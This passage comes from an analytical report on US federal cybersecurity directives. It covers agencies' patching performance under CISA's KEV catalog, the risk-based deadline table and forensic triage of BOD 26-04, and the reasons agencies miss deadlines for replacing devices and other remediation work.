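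Even the higher number is well below the 75 percent that DHS reported for critical and high flaws in fiscal year 2020. Part of the difference is probably that BOD 19-02 deadlines ran from each detection, while a catalog entry has one due date for everyone, so a vulnerable server that appears a month after that date is already late. Bitsight also added some flaws to its scans long after CISA listed them. It began looking for one Microsoft Exchange flaw only in September 2023, when most organizations that patch promptly had presumably already fixed it, and it never saw anyone fix that flaw on time. Its figures are therefore better for comparing agencies with other organizations than for judging how well agencies did.

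### Organizations that the order does not bind

Verizon found that organizations fully fixed 26 percent of listed flaws in 2025, down from 38 percent the year before, and that the median time to do so rose from 32 to 43 days. Organizations partly fixed another 58 percent in 2025 and left 16 percent untouched (Blizine, 2026).

The 43-day median can't cover all the flaws, since organizations never finished fixing most of them. It presumably covers only the quarter that they fixed completely, which makes patching look faster than it was. But "fully fixed" is a strict standard, because an organization that patches 990 of 1,000 laptops has not met it.

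The results look less gloomy when counted by individual instance instead of by organization. Abbasi reported that 65 percent of instances were closed within 28 days of CISA's listing in 2025, down from 73 percent in 2024. But the number of instances rose from 295.8 million to 527.3 million. By those figures, organizations closed about 343 million instances within four weeks in 2025, nearly 60 percent more than the roughly 216 million in 2024, yet more than twice as many were still open at day 28. About 9 percent of instances remained open with no sign of a fix.

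Some of that growth may come from Qualys having more customers or scanning more machines. Qualys also sells automated patching, which Abbasi recommends. But Verizon found a similar increase per organization, which customer growth would not explain. The median organization had 16 listed flaws to patch in 2025, up from 11.

Tenable (2024), citing an earlier Verizon study, reported that 85 percent of listed flaws were still unpatched 30 days after a patch came out. This figure also depends on when the count starts, because CISA often lists a flaw some time after its patch. Counting from the patch date can therefore include weeks or months before organizations were told the flaw was urgent.

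### Does the order make agencies faster?

A gap between listed and unlisted flaws would exist even without any directive. Once attackers use a flaw, it gets into the news and vendors urge customers to patch. CISA's third test also means that every listed flaw has a fix, which some unlisted ones lack. In Vumetric's *Critical vulnerabilities take 4.5 months on average to remediate* (2024), a CISA spokesperson was careful to say only that listing "is associated with faster remediation".

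In the Bitsight study, organizations took a median of 174 days to fix flaws listed in CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog and 621 days to fix unlisted ones, but the directive bound only about a hundred of the 1.4 million organizations in the sample. Severity explains part of the gap, since listed flaws are more often critical. Organizations fixed listed critical flaws 2.6 times as fast as unlisted critical ones, and listed high-severity flaws 1.8 times as fast as unlisted ones. There was almost no difference among medium-severity flaws, so listing by itself evidently didn't make most organizations fix flaws faster.

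Organizations generally fixed flaws with short federal deadlines sooner than flaws with longer ones, even though hardly any of these organizations had to meet the deadlines. This is probably because CISA gives short deadlines to flaws that already alarm people.

Comparing organizations bound by the order with unbound ones on the same flaws removes most of this, because the publicity and the patch are the same for both. The 15-point gap in on-time fixes is therefore the best single piece of evidence that the order works, but it has other possible explanations. Federal agencies tend to be large, and Edwards found that larger organizations fix flaws faster. The agencies also got weekly scan reports from CISA and had separate deadlines under BOD 19-02. Being a government body does not explain the gap, because Edwards's government category, which included state and local bodies, was among the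 slowest.

CISA's 2023 figures also allow a comparison with state and local governments and infrastructure operators that had signed up for its scans. These organizations could see the same catalog and got reports on their own flaws, but CISA did not order them to fix anything. Their share of long-open exposures fell to 69 percent of its starting level, while the federal share fell to 28 percent. If agencies would otherwise have followed the same trend, the order and its enforcement left their share 59 percent lower than it would have been. This is a crude version of a test that nobody published for BOD 19-02. Its main weakness is that the two groups may have started from very different levels, and agencies with a large backlog would have had more easy gains to make.

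Infrastructure operators in CISA's scanning service, which the directive does not bind, later halved their average fixing time to 30 days. Enrollment nearly doubled over the same period, however, and the newcomers may simply have been faster. Lagonsin (2026), in *CISA warns of persistent software flaws in exploits*, reported on a newer CISA review that found infrastructure operators again patching faster than before but still missing CISA's timelines. In contrast, Verizon's broader population was taking longer to patch in 2025. CISA's volunteers may have improved because they get regular reports on their own flaws, or because organizations that volunteer for scanning care more about patching.

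BOD 22-01 therefore probably sped up patching on internet-facing federal systems more than scanning and publicity alone would have. The evidence is weaker than for email, where federal domains pulled far ahead of exempt ones within a year. For systems inside agencies' networks, which must account for most of the 12 million findings, CISA has offered no comparison with organizations outside the order.

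### What the catalog misses

CISA adds a flaw to the catalog only after someone has used it in an attack. *Modeling Local Exploit Hazard* (2026), a paper on estimating the risk from individual flaws, distinguishes this record of past attacks from a forecast, which gives the chance that attackers will use a flaw. The paper warns that multiplying a risk score by catalog status confuses the two.

The delay can be harmful because attackers start early. According to CISA, they used 42 percent of the flaws they exploited on the day of disclosure, half within two days and three quarters within 28 days. A two-week deadline that starts when CISA lists a flaw comes too late for the first victims, but it protects organizations that attackers haven't reached yet. There can be many of these, since many attackers reuse old flaws for years.

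Goldstein and colleagues conceded that focusing on exploited flaws "isn't sufficient" but called it "absolutely necessary". CISA also told organizations not to rely on the catalog alone, and it kept BOD 19-02 in force for other serious flaws on internet-facing systems. Inside agencies' networks, however, BOD 22-01 set the only government-wide deadlines, so flaws not known to be exploited had none. This gap would widen if AI helped attackers find many flaws not previously seen in attacks.

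CISA sometimes lists flaws long after attackers start using them. Help Net Security's *CISA flags another Cisco Catalyst SD-WAN Manager bug as exploited (CVE-2026-20133)* (2026) described an April 2026 batch that included a PaperCut print software flaw that a ransomware affiliate had exploited since early 2023 and a JetBrains TeamCity flaw that attackers had used since early 2024. GreyNoise, which monitors attacks across the internet, had reported exploitation of one of the flaws listed alongside the one in Web Help Desk a year before CISA listed it.

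CISA says a flaw of any age can qualify for the catalog, since agencies may still run old products and attackers may return to them. That is a good reason to list a three-year-old flaw, but it doesn't explain why CISA didn't list it sooner.

At other times CISA is quick. It listed a Cisco firewall flaw on 24 April 2024, the day Cisco's researchers described the espionage campaign that used it, and gave agencies seven days to fix it, according to Tenable. CISA also listed CVE-2026-20133 before Cisco had said that anyone was exploiting it, and the same April batch included a flaw with no public reports of exploitation.

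The catalog doesn't include every exploited flaw. Security Point Break (2026) reports that the security company Recorded Future counted 161 flaws that attackers used in the first half of 2025, more than CISA listed in that period. Recorded Future's *August 2026 CVE Landscape* (2026) lists 73 flaws that organizations should fix first. The company found 31 of them through the catalog and the other 42 through public reports, security vendors' data and decoy machines set up to attract attackers. These are the company's own judgments, and because it sells threat intelligence, it has a reason to show that a free list is not enough.

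CISA replies that evidence of an attack is only one of its three tests, and invites anyone who knows of a missing flaw to report it. Edwards suspects that CISA also skips flaws in software that agencies are unlikely to run, such as Minecraft. That would be sensible for a federal list but would make it less useful to others. *Vulnerability Management Chaining* (2025), a study of how to combine the catalog with vulnerability scores, notes that the catalog can miss targeted attacks that never become public, a gap that would affect federal agencies because they are obvious targets.

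*Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (2023), which presents a system for predicting exploitation, compared patching strategies by how many flaws an organization would have to fix and how well those fixes matched the flaws attackers used. Patching everything in CISA's catalog as of December 2022 did worse than patching every flaw covered by Metasploit, a public toolkit of working exploits. The catalog was only a year old at the time, and CISA had built it for federal agencies rather than for organizations in general.

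### Growth

By Cyble's count, CISA added 187 flaws to the catalog in 2023, 185 in 2024 and 245 in 2025, bringing the total to 1,484. KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026) counted 324 additions between January and 27 November 2026, up from 224 in the same period of 2025. The 2026 additions average nearly one a day and bring the total to about 1,800.

Cisco Talos counted 48,196 new CVEs in 2025, about 200 for every flaw CISA added to its catalog that year. An agency that patched only the listed flaws would still have far fewer to fix than one that patched by severity. But a single entry can require work on thousands of machines, and the Verizon and Qualys figures suggest that organizations outside the government were already falling behind before the increase in 2026.

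Goldstein and colleagues wanted manufacturers to ship software safe enough that a new catalog entry would be "a surprising anomaly". That has not happened. In June 2026, CISA officials wrote that "defenders are already struggling to keep up", citing the fall from 38 to 26 percent in Verizon's data, according to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*. BOD 26-04, which CISA issued that month, kept the catalog but made evidence of exploitation one of four factors in setting a deadline.

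## The three-day deadline of BOD 26-04

On 10 June 2026, CISA replaced its two patching directives, BOD 19-02 and BOD 22-01, with BOD 26-04. Agencies must now answer four yes-or-no questions about each flaw on each machine, and the answers set the deadline. The shortest deadline is three days. Federal patching deadlines had averaged two to three weeks, according to Federal News Network.

### The four questions

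The definitions below come from *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree*, which the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University published as a guide to applying the directive.

- Is the machine publicly exposed? It is if people who have not logged in, or whom the agency has no reason to trust, can reach it over a public network such as the internet. Its location doesn't matter, so a server in a contractor's data center can count.
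- Is the flaw in the KEV catalog?
- Can attackers automate exploitation? They can if software can reliably carry out the first four stages of an attack, which are finding targets, preparing the exploit, delivering it and running it.
- Does the flaw give total control? It does if an attacker can make the vulnerable software do anything, or can read everything on the system. Limited control, or only a small chance of total control, counts as partial.

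For every CVE number, CISA publishes its own answers to the questions about the catalog, automation and control, so agencies only have to work out which of their machines are exposed. Severity scores are no longer used.

### The sixteen combinations

| Exposed? | In the catalog? | Automatable? | Total control? | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 days, with forensic triage |
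| Yes | Yes | No | Yes | 3 days, with forensic triage |
| No | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 days, with forensic triage |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | No | 3 days |
| Yes | No | Yes | Yes | 3 days |
| Yes | Yes | No | No | 14 days |
| No | Yes | Yes | No | 14 days |
| No | Yes | No | Yes | 14 days |
| No | Yes | No | No | 14 days |
| Yes | No | Yes | No | 14 days |
| Yes | No | No | Yes | 14 days |
| Yes | No | No | No | 60 days |
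| No | No | Yes | Yes | 60 days |
| No | No | Yes | No | 60 days |
| No | No | No | Yes | Next upgrade |
| No | No | No | No | Next upgrade |

"Next upgrade" means the agency's next scheduled major upgrade or rebuild of the machine. Forensic triage is a check for signs that someone has already broken in.

According to the table, a flaw gets the three-day deadline if it meets any three of the four conditions. AFCEA's *CISA Issues Binding Directive on Security Updates to Federal Agencies* reports that Chris Butera, CISA's acting executive assistant director for cybersecurity, described the rule the same way to reporters. Press accounts differ, however. Federal News Network reported that three conditions are enough, while CyberScoop gave the example of a flaw that meets all four.

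Agencies must do triage for a listed flaw that gives total control if the machine is exposed or attackers can automate the exploit. Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026) is slightly wrong to describe triage as required for every listed flaw that gives total control. If neither condition is met, the agency has 14 days and doesn't have to do triage.

Of the four answers, catalog status by itself sets a 14-day deadline, exposure or automation by itself sets a 60-day deadline, and total control by itself sets no deadline before the next upgrade.

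Compared with the old rules, BOD 26-04 tightens deadlines most for listed flaws on exposed machines. It loosens them most for unlisted flaws on exposed machines if attackers can't automate the exploit and would gain only partial control. Agencies now have 60 days to fix these, up from 15 for critical flaws and 30 for high ones under BOD 19-02. Unlisted flaws inside agencies' networks previously had no government-wide deadline, but agencies must now fix those that attackers can exploit automatically within 60 days.

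The "next upgrade" tier covers only unlisted flaws on machines that aren't exposed. Neither of the revoked directives had set a deadline for those.

### Three flaws in the table

Ivanti Sentry is a gateway between employees' phones and internal systems such as email. The security newsletter ENKVA reported two very serious flaws in it, one of them in the catalog, and judged that Sentry met all four conditions. An agency would therefore have three days to patch it and would have to check for intruders. If attackers had not yet used the flaw, the other three conditions would still require a patch within three days, but not the check for intruders.

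CVE-2015-3246 is a flaw in libuser, a Linux component that manages user accounts. An attacker can use it only after getting onto the machine some other way (Compliance Hub Wiki, 2026). If CISA rates the flaw as giving total control but not automatable, it has two yes answers on an internal server, and the fix is due in 14 days. That matches the two weeks CISA reportedly gave agencies when it listed the flaw.

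But the exposure question is about the machine, not the component. On a public web server, the same libuser flaw would get three yes answers, so the agency would have three days to fix it and would also have to do a triage, even though nobody can reach the flaw directly from the internet. Read literally, the table gives one agency two deadlines for the same flaw, depending on the machine.

The third example is invented. A personnel program on an internal server has a flaw that gives an attacker total control, but the attacker has to trick a particular employee into opening a file. Nobody has used the flaw in an attack. The only yes answer is for total control, so the agency can wait for the next upgrade, which might be a year away. If CISA then learns of an attack and lists the flaw, the agency has 14 days to fix it, so it has to keep watching any flaw it defers.

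### Taking a machine off the internet

Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*, from the law firm Covington, also notes that the deadlines change with the facts, and that an agency can shift its own deadline by removing a system from the internet.

According to the table, taking an exposed machine off the internet extends the deadline for every unlisted flaw on it, for example from three days to 60. Listed flaws get more time only if they meet exactly one of the automation and control conditions. A listed flaw that meets both stays at three days with triage, because an attacker who gets in elsewhere could use it to spread through the network.

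Tenable's *How CISA BOD 26-04 redefines vulnerability management metrics for security leaders* (2026) reports that 76.7 percent of flaws can move to a longer deadline. The table implies that nearly all flaws can, since only a small fraction of CVEs are in the catalog. Tenable may not have counted flaws whose deadline moves from 60 days to the next upgrade.

CISA wants agencies to expose fewer machines, so this incentive is mostly good. Paubox's *CISA orders agencies to patch the most dangerous flaws within three days* explains that the directive prioritizes the edge of the network over the core because attackers already inside tend to use the system's own tools rather than flaws in products. Agencies are supposed to counter those attackers in other ways, such as dividing up their networks and using stronger logins.

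Agencies also have an incentive to decide that a machine isn't exposed when the answer is unclear. In a post from the security company runZero, Tod Beardsley and Colin Dupreay describe the kind of case they expect people to struggle with. Suppose someone discovers a flaw that could make a firewall let everything through, but there is no evidence that attackers have used it. The machines behind the firewall are still out of reach, but they are less safe than the agency thought.

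CISA checks these decisions in two ways. Agencies must tag every exposed machine and attest every quarter to their exposed addresses and domain names. CISA also keeps scanning from outside, though it can miss a machine that the agency has left off its list.

### Forensic triage

Installing a patch stops new attackers from using the flaw but doesn't remove one who has already used it. An intruder who got in on Monday may have created an account, copied passwords or installed a program that lets them return. If the agency patches on Wednesday, any of these will still work, even though the scanner reports the machine as fixed.

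For the most dangerous listed flaws, the directive therefore requires agencies to check whether someone compromised the machine before they patched it. CISA's guidance recommends a schedule that starts when CISA adds the flaw to the catalog. Inside Privacy summarizes it as follows:

| Hours after listing | What the agency does |
|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | Decides whether the flaw requires triage, calls in the response team and sets up communications that don't depend on systems an intruder may control |
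| 2 to 24 | Saves evidence that would vanish when the machine loses power, such as the contents of its memory, then installs critical patches |
| 6 to 24 | Starts to contain the affected systems without destroying evidence or tipping off the intruder |
| 24 to 48 | Looks for unauthorized access, movement to other machines, ways back in and stolen data |
| 48 to 72 | Reports what happened, what it did and what should come next |

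The order of the work matters because restarting a machine to install a patch erases its memory, which may hold the only trace of an intruder. Agencies that patch as fast as they can, as earlier directives encouraged, may destroy the evidence that BOD 26-04 asks them to examine.

Butera told reporters that CISA chose three days instead of 24 hours because agencies would be able to meet the longer deadline. For flaws that require triage, however, agencies that follow the guidance still have only 24 hours to patch, and spend the other two days investigating.

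A small commission may not have staff with the skills to do triage. Butera said CISA can help with the analysis. But when CISA lists a flaw in a widely used product, many agencies will need that help in the same three days. Nitin Natarajan, CISA's deputy director under President Biden, told Reuters (2026) that the agency had lost funding and expertise, and warned that it needed the capacity to handle tighter deadlines.

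### How much time attackers leave

CISA argues that deadlines should be shorter because attackers who use AI may leave agencies less time between the release of a patch and the first attacks. Attackers can compare the old code with the patched code, see what changed and attack anyone who hasn't updated. AI can help them make that comparison and write the exploit faster.

There is little measured evidence that attackers are moving faster. Reuters reported that the time they need had shrunk from months, weeks or days to hours "in at least some cases", but did not count the cases. It named Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.4-Cyber as models that had raised concern. The Verizon figures that CISA officials cited when they issued the directive show that organizations patch slowly, but do not measure how quickly attackers strike.

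The most useful figures on the time between disclosure and first attack are still CISA's older ones, which probably predate these models. In those figures, half of exploited flaws were first attacked within two days of disclosure and three quarters within 28 days. If an agency starts counting on the day of disclosure, attackers have already used half of these flaws by the time a three-day deadline arrives. Another quarter are first attacked between day 2 and day 28, so cutting the deadline from 14 days to three would put the agency ahead of the first attack for at most a quarter of exploited flaws.

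This understates the benefit, because the first attack usually hits someone else. If an unpatched machine has, say, a 2 percent chance of being attacked each day, the chance is about 6 percent over three days and 25 percent over 14. A three-day deadline therefore helps even after attacks have begun, and it helps more if AI lets attackers reach more targets each day.

AI could also help attackers find flaws that nobody else knows about, but deadlines can't help with those because there is no patch to install. The three-day rule for unlisted flaws is the part of the directive that best fits the concern about AI. It applies to exposed machines when attackers can automate the exploit and gain total control. Under BOD 22-01, a flaw got a deadline only after there was evidence of an attack, but agencies now have to act on what an attacker could do. AFCEA quoted Butera as arguing that defenders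 "cannot afford to take weeks to patch systems that can be autonomously exploited."

### From the executive order to the directive

CISA issued BOD 26-04 eight days after President Trump signed an executive order on AI, but officials had been working on shorter deadlines since before the order. On 1 May 2026, Reuters' *US officials weigh cutting deadlines to fix digital flaws* reported that Nick Andersen, CISA's acting director, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, were discussing a cut to three days. Some catalog entries already had deadlines that short, including the Web Help Desk flaw in March and, according to ExecutiveGov's *AI-Driven Cyber Threats Push Federal Agencies Toward Faster Vulnerability Patching*, several recent ones by mid-May. There were 31 such entries by the day CISA issued the directive, according to the runZero post.

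The executive order was also in draft by then. Politico published a leaked version on 22 May, and on 2 June Trump signed a text that Lawfare describes as nearly identical. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Secretary of Homeland Security 30 days to issue binding operational directives and other guidance, through CISA, to "expedite and prioritize the cyber defense" of civilian federal systems. The Secretary had to consult OMB, the national security adviser and the national cyber director. The order did not mention patching deadlines.

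The order probably affected the date of the directive more than its content, because CISA could hardly have chosen a topic, drafted the rules, tested them on an agency's data and consulted everyone in eight days. Butera said CISA had discussed the new time frames with a few agencies beforehand, and Reuters reported that officials were considering a three-day rule at least 40 days before the directive.

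The plan also seems to have changed in those 40 days. Reuters described three days as the new default for actively exploited flaws. In the final version, listed flaws get three days only if they meet two more conditions, and 14 days otherwise. CISA also applied the three-day deadline to some flaws with no known exploitation. Neither CISA nor Reuters has explained the difference, but the final rule addresses part of an objection that Kecia Hoyt of the threat intelligence firm Flashpoint raised in the Reuters story. She said that patches can need detailed testing first and that three days was "simply impossible for some environments."

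Other parts of the executive order could add to agencies' patching work. The order directed the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse with AI companies and infrastructure operators to find software flaws, confirm them and coordinate the patches. If that works, vendors will release more patches, and agencies will have more flaws to assess using the table. The order also directed CISA to help agencies get access to AI security tools and the government's personnel office to expand the hiring of security specialists, which might help agencies keep up.

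### Can agencies patch in three days?

Butera argues that agencies can find the time to patch a few flaws much faster by leaving most of the rest for later. CISA applied the table to the flaws at one large civilian agency, which Butera did not name. About 1 percent fell into the three-day tier, and more than 60 percent could wait for the next upgrade. AFCEA reported the result as if it covered all federal agencies, but Federal News Network and CyberScoop both attribute it to one.

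The 1 percent may still be a large number of repairs. Tenable describes the test as counting each flaw on each machine, so the agency may have hundreds of thousands of flaws. If it had 500,000, 1 percent would be 5,000 repairs in three days.

CISA also seems to have counted the flaws open at the time, which underrepresents flaws that agencies fix quickly, because they drop out of the count sooner. For example, if urgent flaws stay open for 14 days on average and the others for 140, urgent flaws could make up 1 percent of the open flaws on a given day but about 9 percent of the new ones. The real figure depends on how fast the agency patched each kind, which CISA hasn't published.

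The time that agencies save by deferring is also uncertain. The revoked directives set no deadline for flaws in the "next upgrade" tier, so agencies save time only if their own rules required them to patch these flaws sooner. Some agencies have such rules, as DHS did for its own workstations.

Beardsley, who ran the KEV section at CISA before joining runZero, expects three-day deadlines to be frequent and wrote that he was "dubious" that more than a hundred agencies could keep up that pace today. He did welcome the clearer rules, since it had always been "a little mysterious" why some entries had unusually short deadlines. His company sells tools for finding exposed machines, which agencies will need for this directive, but that gives him little reason to predict that they will fail.

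Past compliance supports Beardsley's view, at least at the start. In their best years, federal agencies took a median of six days to fix critical internet-facing flaws. Bitsight found that agencies met the deadline for only about half of the critical listed flaws due within a week. In both cases, the deadlines were at least twice as long as the new three-day one.

Network equipment may be the hardest to fix within three days. Tenable cites research by the Cyentia Institute that found organizations took 36 days to fix half of the flaws on Windows systems and 369 days to fix half of those on network appliances. If organizations fixed a constant share of the remaining flaws each day, they would fix about 6 percent of the Windows flaws in three days and less than 1 percent of those on appliances. To fix 90 percent in three days, they would have to fix half in less than one day.

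These figures cover flaws of every kind, most of which nobody was hurrying to fix, so agencies should do much better on the urgent ones. The gap between appliances and Windows machines is still worrying, because many appliances, such as firewalls and remote-access gateways, face the internet and will often fall into the three-day tier. Windows machines, which organizations patch fastest, are more often inside the network.

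Agencies that can't patch an unlisted flaw in time can take the machine off the internet and gain at least 60 days. That works for a forgotten test server but is harder for a remote-access gateway, which is useless offline.

### The phases and the evidence so far

The directive takes effect in three steps. Agencies had to start updating their patching policies immediately, including how they handle listed flaws. Within 60 days, those policies had to support continuing remediation, and within 180 days, agencies must start to follow the deadlines in the table. FedRAMP (2026) gives these dates as 7 August and 7 December. The sixtieth day was a Sunday, which may be why FedRAMP gives the Friday before it.

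CISA revoked BOD 19-02 in June, but the new deadlines for unlisted flaws don't start until December. If the revocation took effect immediately and CISA made no interim arrangement, unlisted flaws on internet-facing systems have no government-wide deadline for the six months in between.

Flaws in the catalog still have due dates. In August, CISA reportedly gave agencies three days to fix CVE-2019-1068, a seven-year-old flaw that lets attackers run code on Microsoft's SQL Server database software, and two weeks to fix the libuser flaw from 2015. BOD 22-01 originally set a six-month default for flaws that old. A catalog due date applies to every agency, while the table's deadline also depends on whether the machine is exposed. CISA seems to have set these dates by assuming where such software usually runs.

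No public compliance data exist for BOD 26-04 yet. The due dates since June show only what CISA asked for. CISA has not published results from its scans, which should be able to show whether agencies fixed exposed machines on time but could not show whether they did the triage.

Cloud providers face a firmer deadline than the agencies do. FedRAMP had planned to make its new vulnerability rules mandatory in June 2027, with a grace period until January 2028. After BOD 26-04 came out, it made the rules start earlier, to match the directive, and moved the end of the grace period to 7 March 2027. Providers that don't follow the rules after that will lose their certification. FedRAMP also requires them to assume that attackers can automate an exploit unless they have evidence otherwise, which puts more flaws in the faster tiers.

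## Why agencies miss directive deadlines

Agencies can often install a patch within days, but some directives require slower work, such as replacing routers or redesigning a network. GAO tracked three directives that required very different kinds of work, and the results for all three come mostly from agencies' own reports.

### Removing, replacing and redesigning

| Directive | Work ordered | Deadline | Reported result |
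|---|---|---|---|
| BOD 17-01 (September 2017) | Remove Kaspersky software | Start removal within 90 days | Finished by April 2018, after about 7 months |
| BOD 16-02 (September 2016) | Patch, reconfigure or replace more than 11,000 network devices | 45 days, or file a plan | About half done in 6 months, all by October 2018 |
| BOD 18-02 (May 2018) | Fix serious weaknesses in the most important systems | 30 days, or file a plan | 36 of 196 fixed on time, 75 still open in October 2019 |

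Agencies complied with the Kaspersky order quickly, partly because most had little to do. Ten of the 12 agencies in GAO's sample found no Kaspersky products. Another removed them within 60 days, and the last finished on 6 December 2017, a week before the deadline to start removing them. The work was also easy to define, since staff could search for a product by name and uninstall it. DHS did not ask agencies to look for Kaspersky code inside other companies' products, which would have been much harder.

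DHS issued BOD 16-02 in response to hacking tools aimed at firewalls and threats to certain Cisco equipment. CISA's *BOD 16-02* treats the flaws as critical whatever their severity scores. In the first six months, agencies fixed about half of the affected devices by patching them and upgrading outdated software. CISA officials said agencies missed the deadline because they had to replace many old devices, replace others that were critical to their missions, and adjust default settings. Of the 12 agencies that GAO sampled, five finished within 45 days. Five more filed plans and finished between April 2017 and October 2018, and the other two could not show that they had finished.

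If agencies had kept halving the number of unfixed devices every six months, about 700 would have remained in October 2018, but agencies reported none. They may have made a final push, or some may have been too quick to report devices as fixed, and self-reported figures can't show which.

Agencies were slowest to fix weaknesses in the high value assets covered by BOD 18-02, fixing only 18 percent within 30 days. DHS reported 30 percent for its own performance measure, and the figures may differ because they cover different periods. Many of the weaknesses were in how agencies had divided up their networks or how easily attackers could fool their staff. Fixing those can require new equipment, training and months of testing. One agency expected a network redesign to take more than a year. Another missed the 30-day deadline and did not send the monthly reports that DHS required.

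DHS also fell behind on its assessments. Agencies had reported 212 assets in the most critical tier, and DHS was supposed to give each one a simulated attack and a design review every three years, or about 142 assessments a year. It completed only 73 in fiscal year 2019, and the program's manager said DHS lacked the resources to do them all. At that pace, one full round would take almost six years. Agencies also could not begin assessing the other 639 assets, because DHS had not yet written the guidance for doing so.

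### Equipment that nobody supports

Unsupported equipment was one of the main causes of delay under BOD 16-02. A device becomes unsupported when its manufacturer stops looking for flaws in it and stops releasing patches, according to CISA's *Reducing the Attack Surface for End-of-Support Edge Devices* (2026). The usual sign is a serious flaw that stays open because no patch exists. The agency then has to buy a replacement, configure it and switch over.

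CISA issued BOD 26-02 on 5 February 2026 to deal with unsupported edge devices, meaning firewalls, routers and similar equipment at a network's boundary. The Hacker News' *CISA Orders Removal of Unsupported Edge Devices to Reduce Federal Network Risk* (2026) and Infosecurity Magazine's *US Agencies Told to Scrap End of Support Edge Devices* describe the directive's schedule.

| Deadline | What agencies must do |
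|---|---|
| Immediately | Update devices that run unsupported software, if the vendor still supports the device |
| 5 May 2026 (3 months) | Find the devices on CISA's list of unsupported equipment and report them |
| 5 February 2027 (12 months) | Replace listed devices whose support ends by that date, and inventory other edge devices that have lost support or will within a year |
| 5 August 2027 (18 months) | Replace all other unsupported edge devices they have found |
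| 5 February 2028 (24 months) | Have a process that keeps finding edge devices and tracks when their support ends |

Help Net Security's *CISA orders US federal agencies to replace unsupported edge devices* (2026) interprets the 12-month deadline more narrowly, as covering devices that have already lost support.

These deadlines are much more realistic than the 45 days of 2016, but they are still demanding, because agencies took about two years to finish the work under BOD 16-02, though the two jobs may differ in size. Federal News Network's *CISA tells agencies to identify, upgrade unsupported edge devices* (2026) reports that Nick Andersen, then CISA's head of cybersecurity, said the 12 months would give agencies time for a thorough inventory and that many would have to buy new devices.

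He also said CISA would not publish its device list, which will make it harder for outsiders to measure compliance. The first replacement deadline is two months away.

The duty to keep finding old devices may turn out to be the most useful part of BOD 26-02. In September 2025, CISA's *ED 25-03* told agencies to disconnect unsupported Cisco ASA devices, the same family of firewalls that BOD 16-02 had covered nine years earlier. Devices that were current in 2016 may have lost support since then, so this isn't evidence that agencies ignored the first order, but it does show why replacing devices once isn't enough. SANS, a security training organization, notes that CISA aligned BOD 26-02 with an existing OMB document on managing information, so the directive's main addition is probably its deadlines.

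### Devices missing from the inventory

An agency can't replace a firewall that it doesn't know it has. This problem shows when the number of affected machines keeps growing after the work is supposed to be under way, as staff or outside scans find more.

In December 2023, OMB gave agencies until September 2024 to inventory networked devices other than ordinary computers, such as building controls and laboratory equipment. GAO's *OMB Action Needed to Ensure Agencies Secure Their Networked Devices* (2026) found that two years after the deadline, 15 of 22 large civilian agencies had an inventory. Eleven were keeping theirs up to date, ten had all the required details for each device, and only seven had done all three.

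Agencies cited technical limits, a lack of resources and competing priorities. GAO also blamed OMB for not issuing guidance for fiscal year 2026, which left agencies without "a clear imperative" to do the work. The missing guidance can explain only part of the delay, because at least seven agencies missed the original deadline in September 2024, when OMB's first instructions were less than a year old.

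GAO recommended that OMB update its guidance and oversee the work, and OMB did not comment. The automated searches CISA required in BOD 23-01 should also help, but the 2026 figures suggest that agencies still have trouble with less familiar kinds of equipment. That matters for BOD 26-02 because agencies must replace the unsupported edge devices they have identified, so any device they overlook could stay in place past every deadline.

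### Vendors and systems that have to stay running

Sometimes an agency knows what to fix but can't make the change because a vendor controls it. If dozens of agencies miss the same requirement at the same time, a shared vendor is a likely reason, as with the requirement to disable the 3DES cipher in email.

CISA can do more about this than any single agency because it can ask the main suppliers about a requirement before issuing it, and negotiate with them on behalf of all their federal customers. Agencies can also write security duties into their contracts, which BOD 26-04 requires them to review. BOD 26-02 applies to contracts for managed network hardware and hosted services, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *CISA Shifts Federal Cyber Security Landscape with Sweeping Mandate*. New terms may take a while to have any effect, though, since an agency often has to wait for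 a renewal or pay for a change.

Other systems are under the agency's control but too important to switch off, such as the IRS machines that taxpayers needed to file returns. The patch or new device for these systems is usually available, but the agency has not scheduled the installation or keeps postponing it.

An agency can often avoid a long outage by setting up the replacement next to the old device, testing it, then moving the traffic over. That takes time and a second device, so it suits a one-year deadline better than a 45-day one. CISA seems to have written BOD 26-02 with this in mind. Agencies may skip an immediate software update that would harm a critical function, but the press accounts don't mention a similar exception for replacing the device later.

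### Too few specialists

Agencies told GAO they lacked the expertise to meet some technical requirements. DHS officials said many agencies struggled with the complexity of DMARC. When an agency keeps up with routine patches but stalls on unfamiliar work until it gets outside help, the likely cause is a shortage of specialists.

The government has incomplete information about its shortage of cybersecurity staff. GAO made 23 recommendations to five departments on how they plan and manage their cybersecurity workforce. The Commerce Department expected to finish acting on one of them, on analyzing what staff it has and needs, by 20 December 2026. The Office of Personnel Management launched a dashboard in 2023 to show cybersecurity staffing across the government, but by March 2026 its future was in doubt, as the title of GAO's *Evidence-Based Decision Needed for the Future of OPM's Dashboard*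 (2026) indicates.

Contractors can fill some of the gap, but the government may have to prepare before agencies can hire them. For the second tier of high value assets, DHS first had to work with the General Services Administration to add qualified assessors to a purchasing list.

Smaller agencies probably have the most trouble. In TechTarget's *What CISA's new remediation directive means for CISOs*, Forrester analyst Erik Nost said that typically only large agencies and companies have the resources to meet the deadlines in BOD 26-04. This is consistent with the shortage of specialists, but large agencies also have more machines to fix and more offices to coordinate. The public data on federal patching don't separate agencies by size, so the prediction is hard to check.

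### Money that arrives too late

A directive doesn't come with funding. In March 2019, DHS suggested that OMB review agencies' budgets to make sure they were using the money they had and paying for training or for staff with the right skills, and that it give them extra funds to carry out directives. CISA officials said OMB had contacted agencies whose plans listed budget as an obstacle and was discussing how it could help. GAO did not report whether any agency got more money.

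The federal budget calendar makes replacement work especially hard to pay for. Agencies normally send OMB their budget requests about a year before the fiscal year starts, so they should already have submitted their fiscal year 2027 requests when CISA issued BOD 26-02 in February 2026. Both replacement deadlines fall before that fiscal year ends in September 2027. The first budget agencies could have planned around the directive is for fiscal year 2028, which starts two months after the second deadline.

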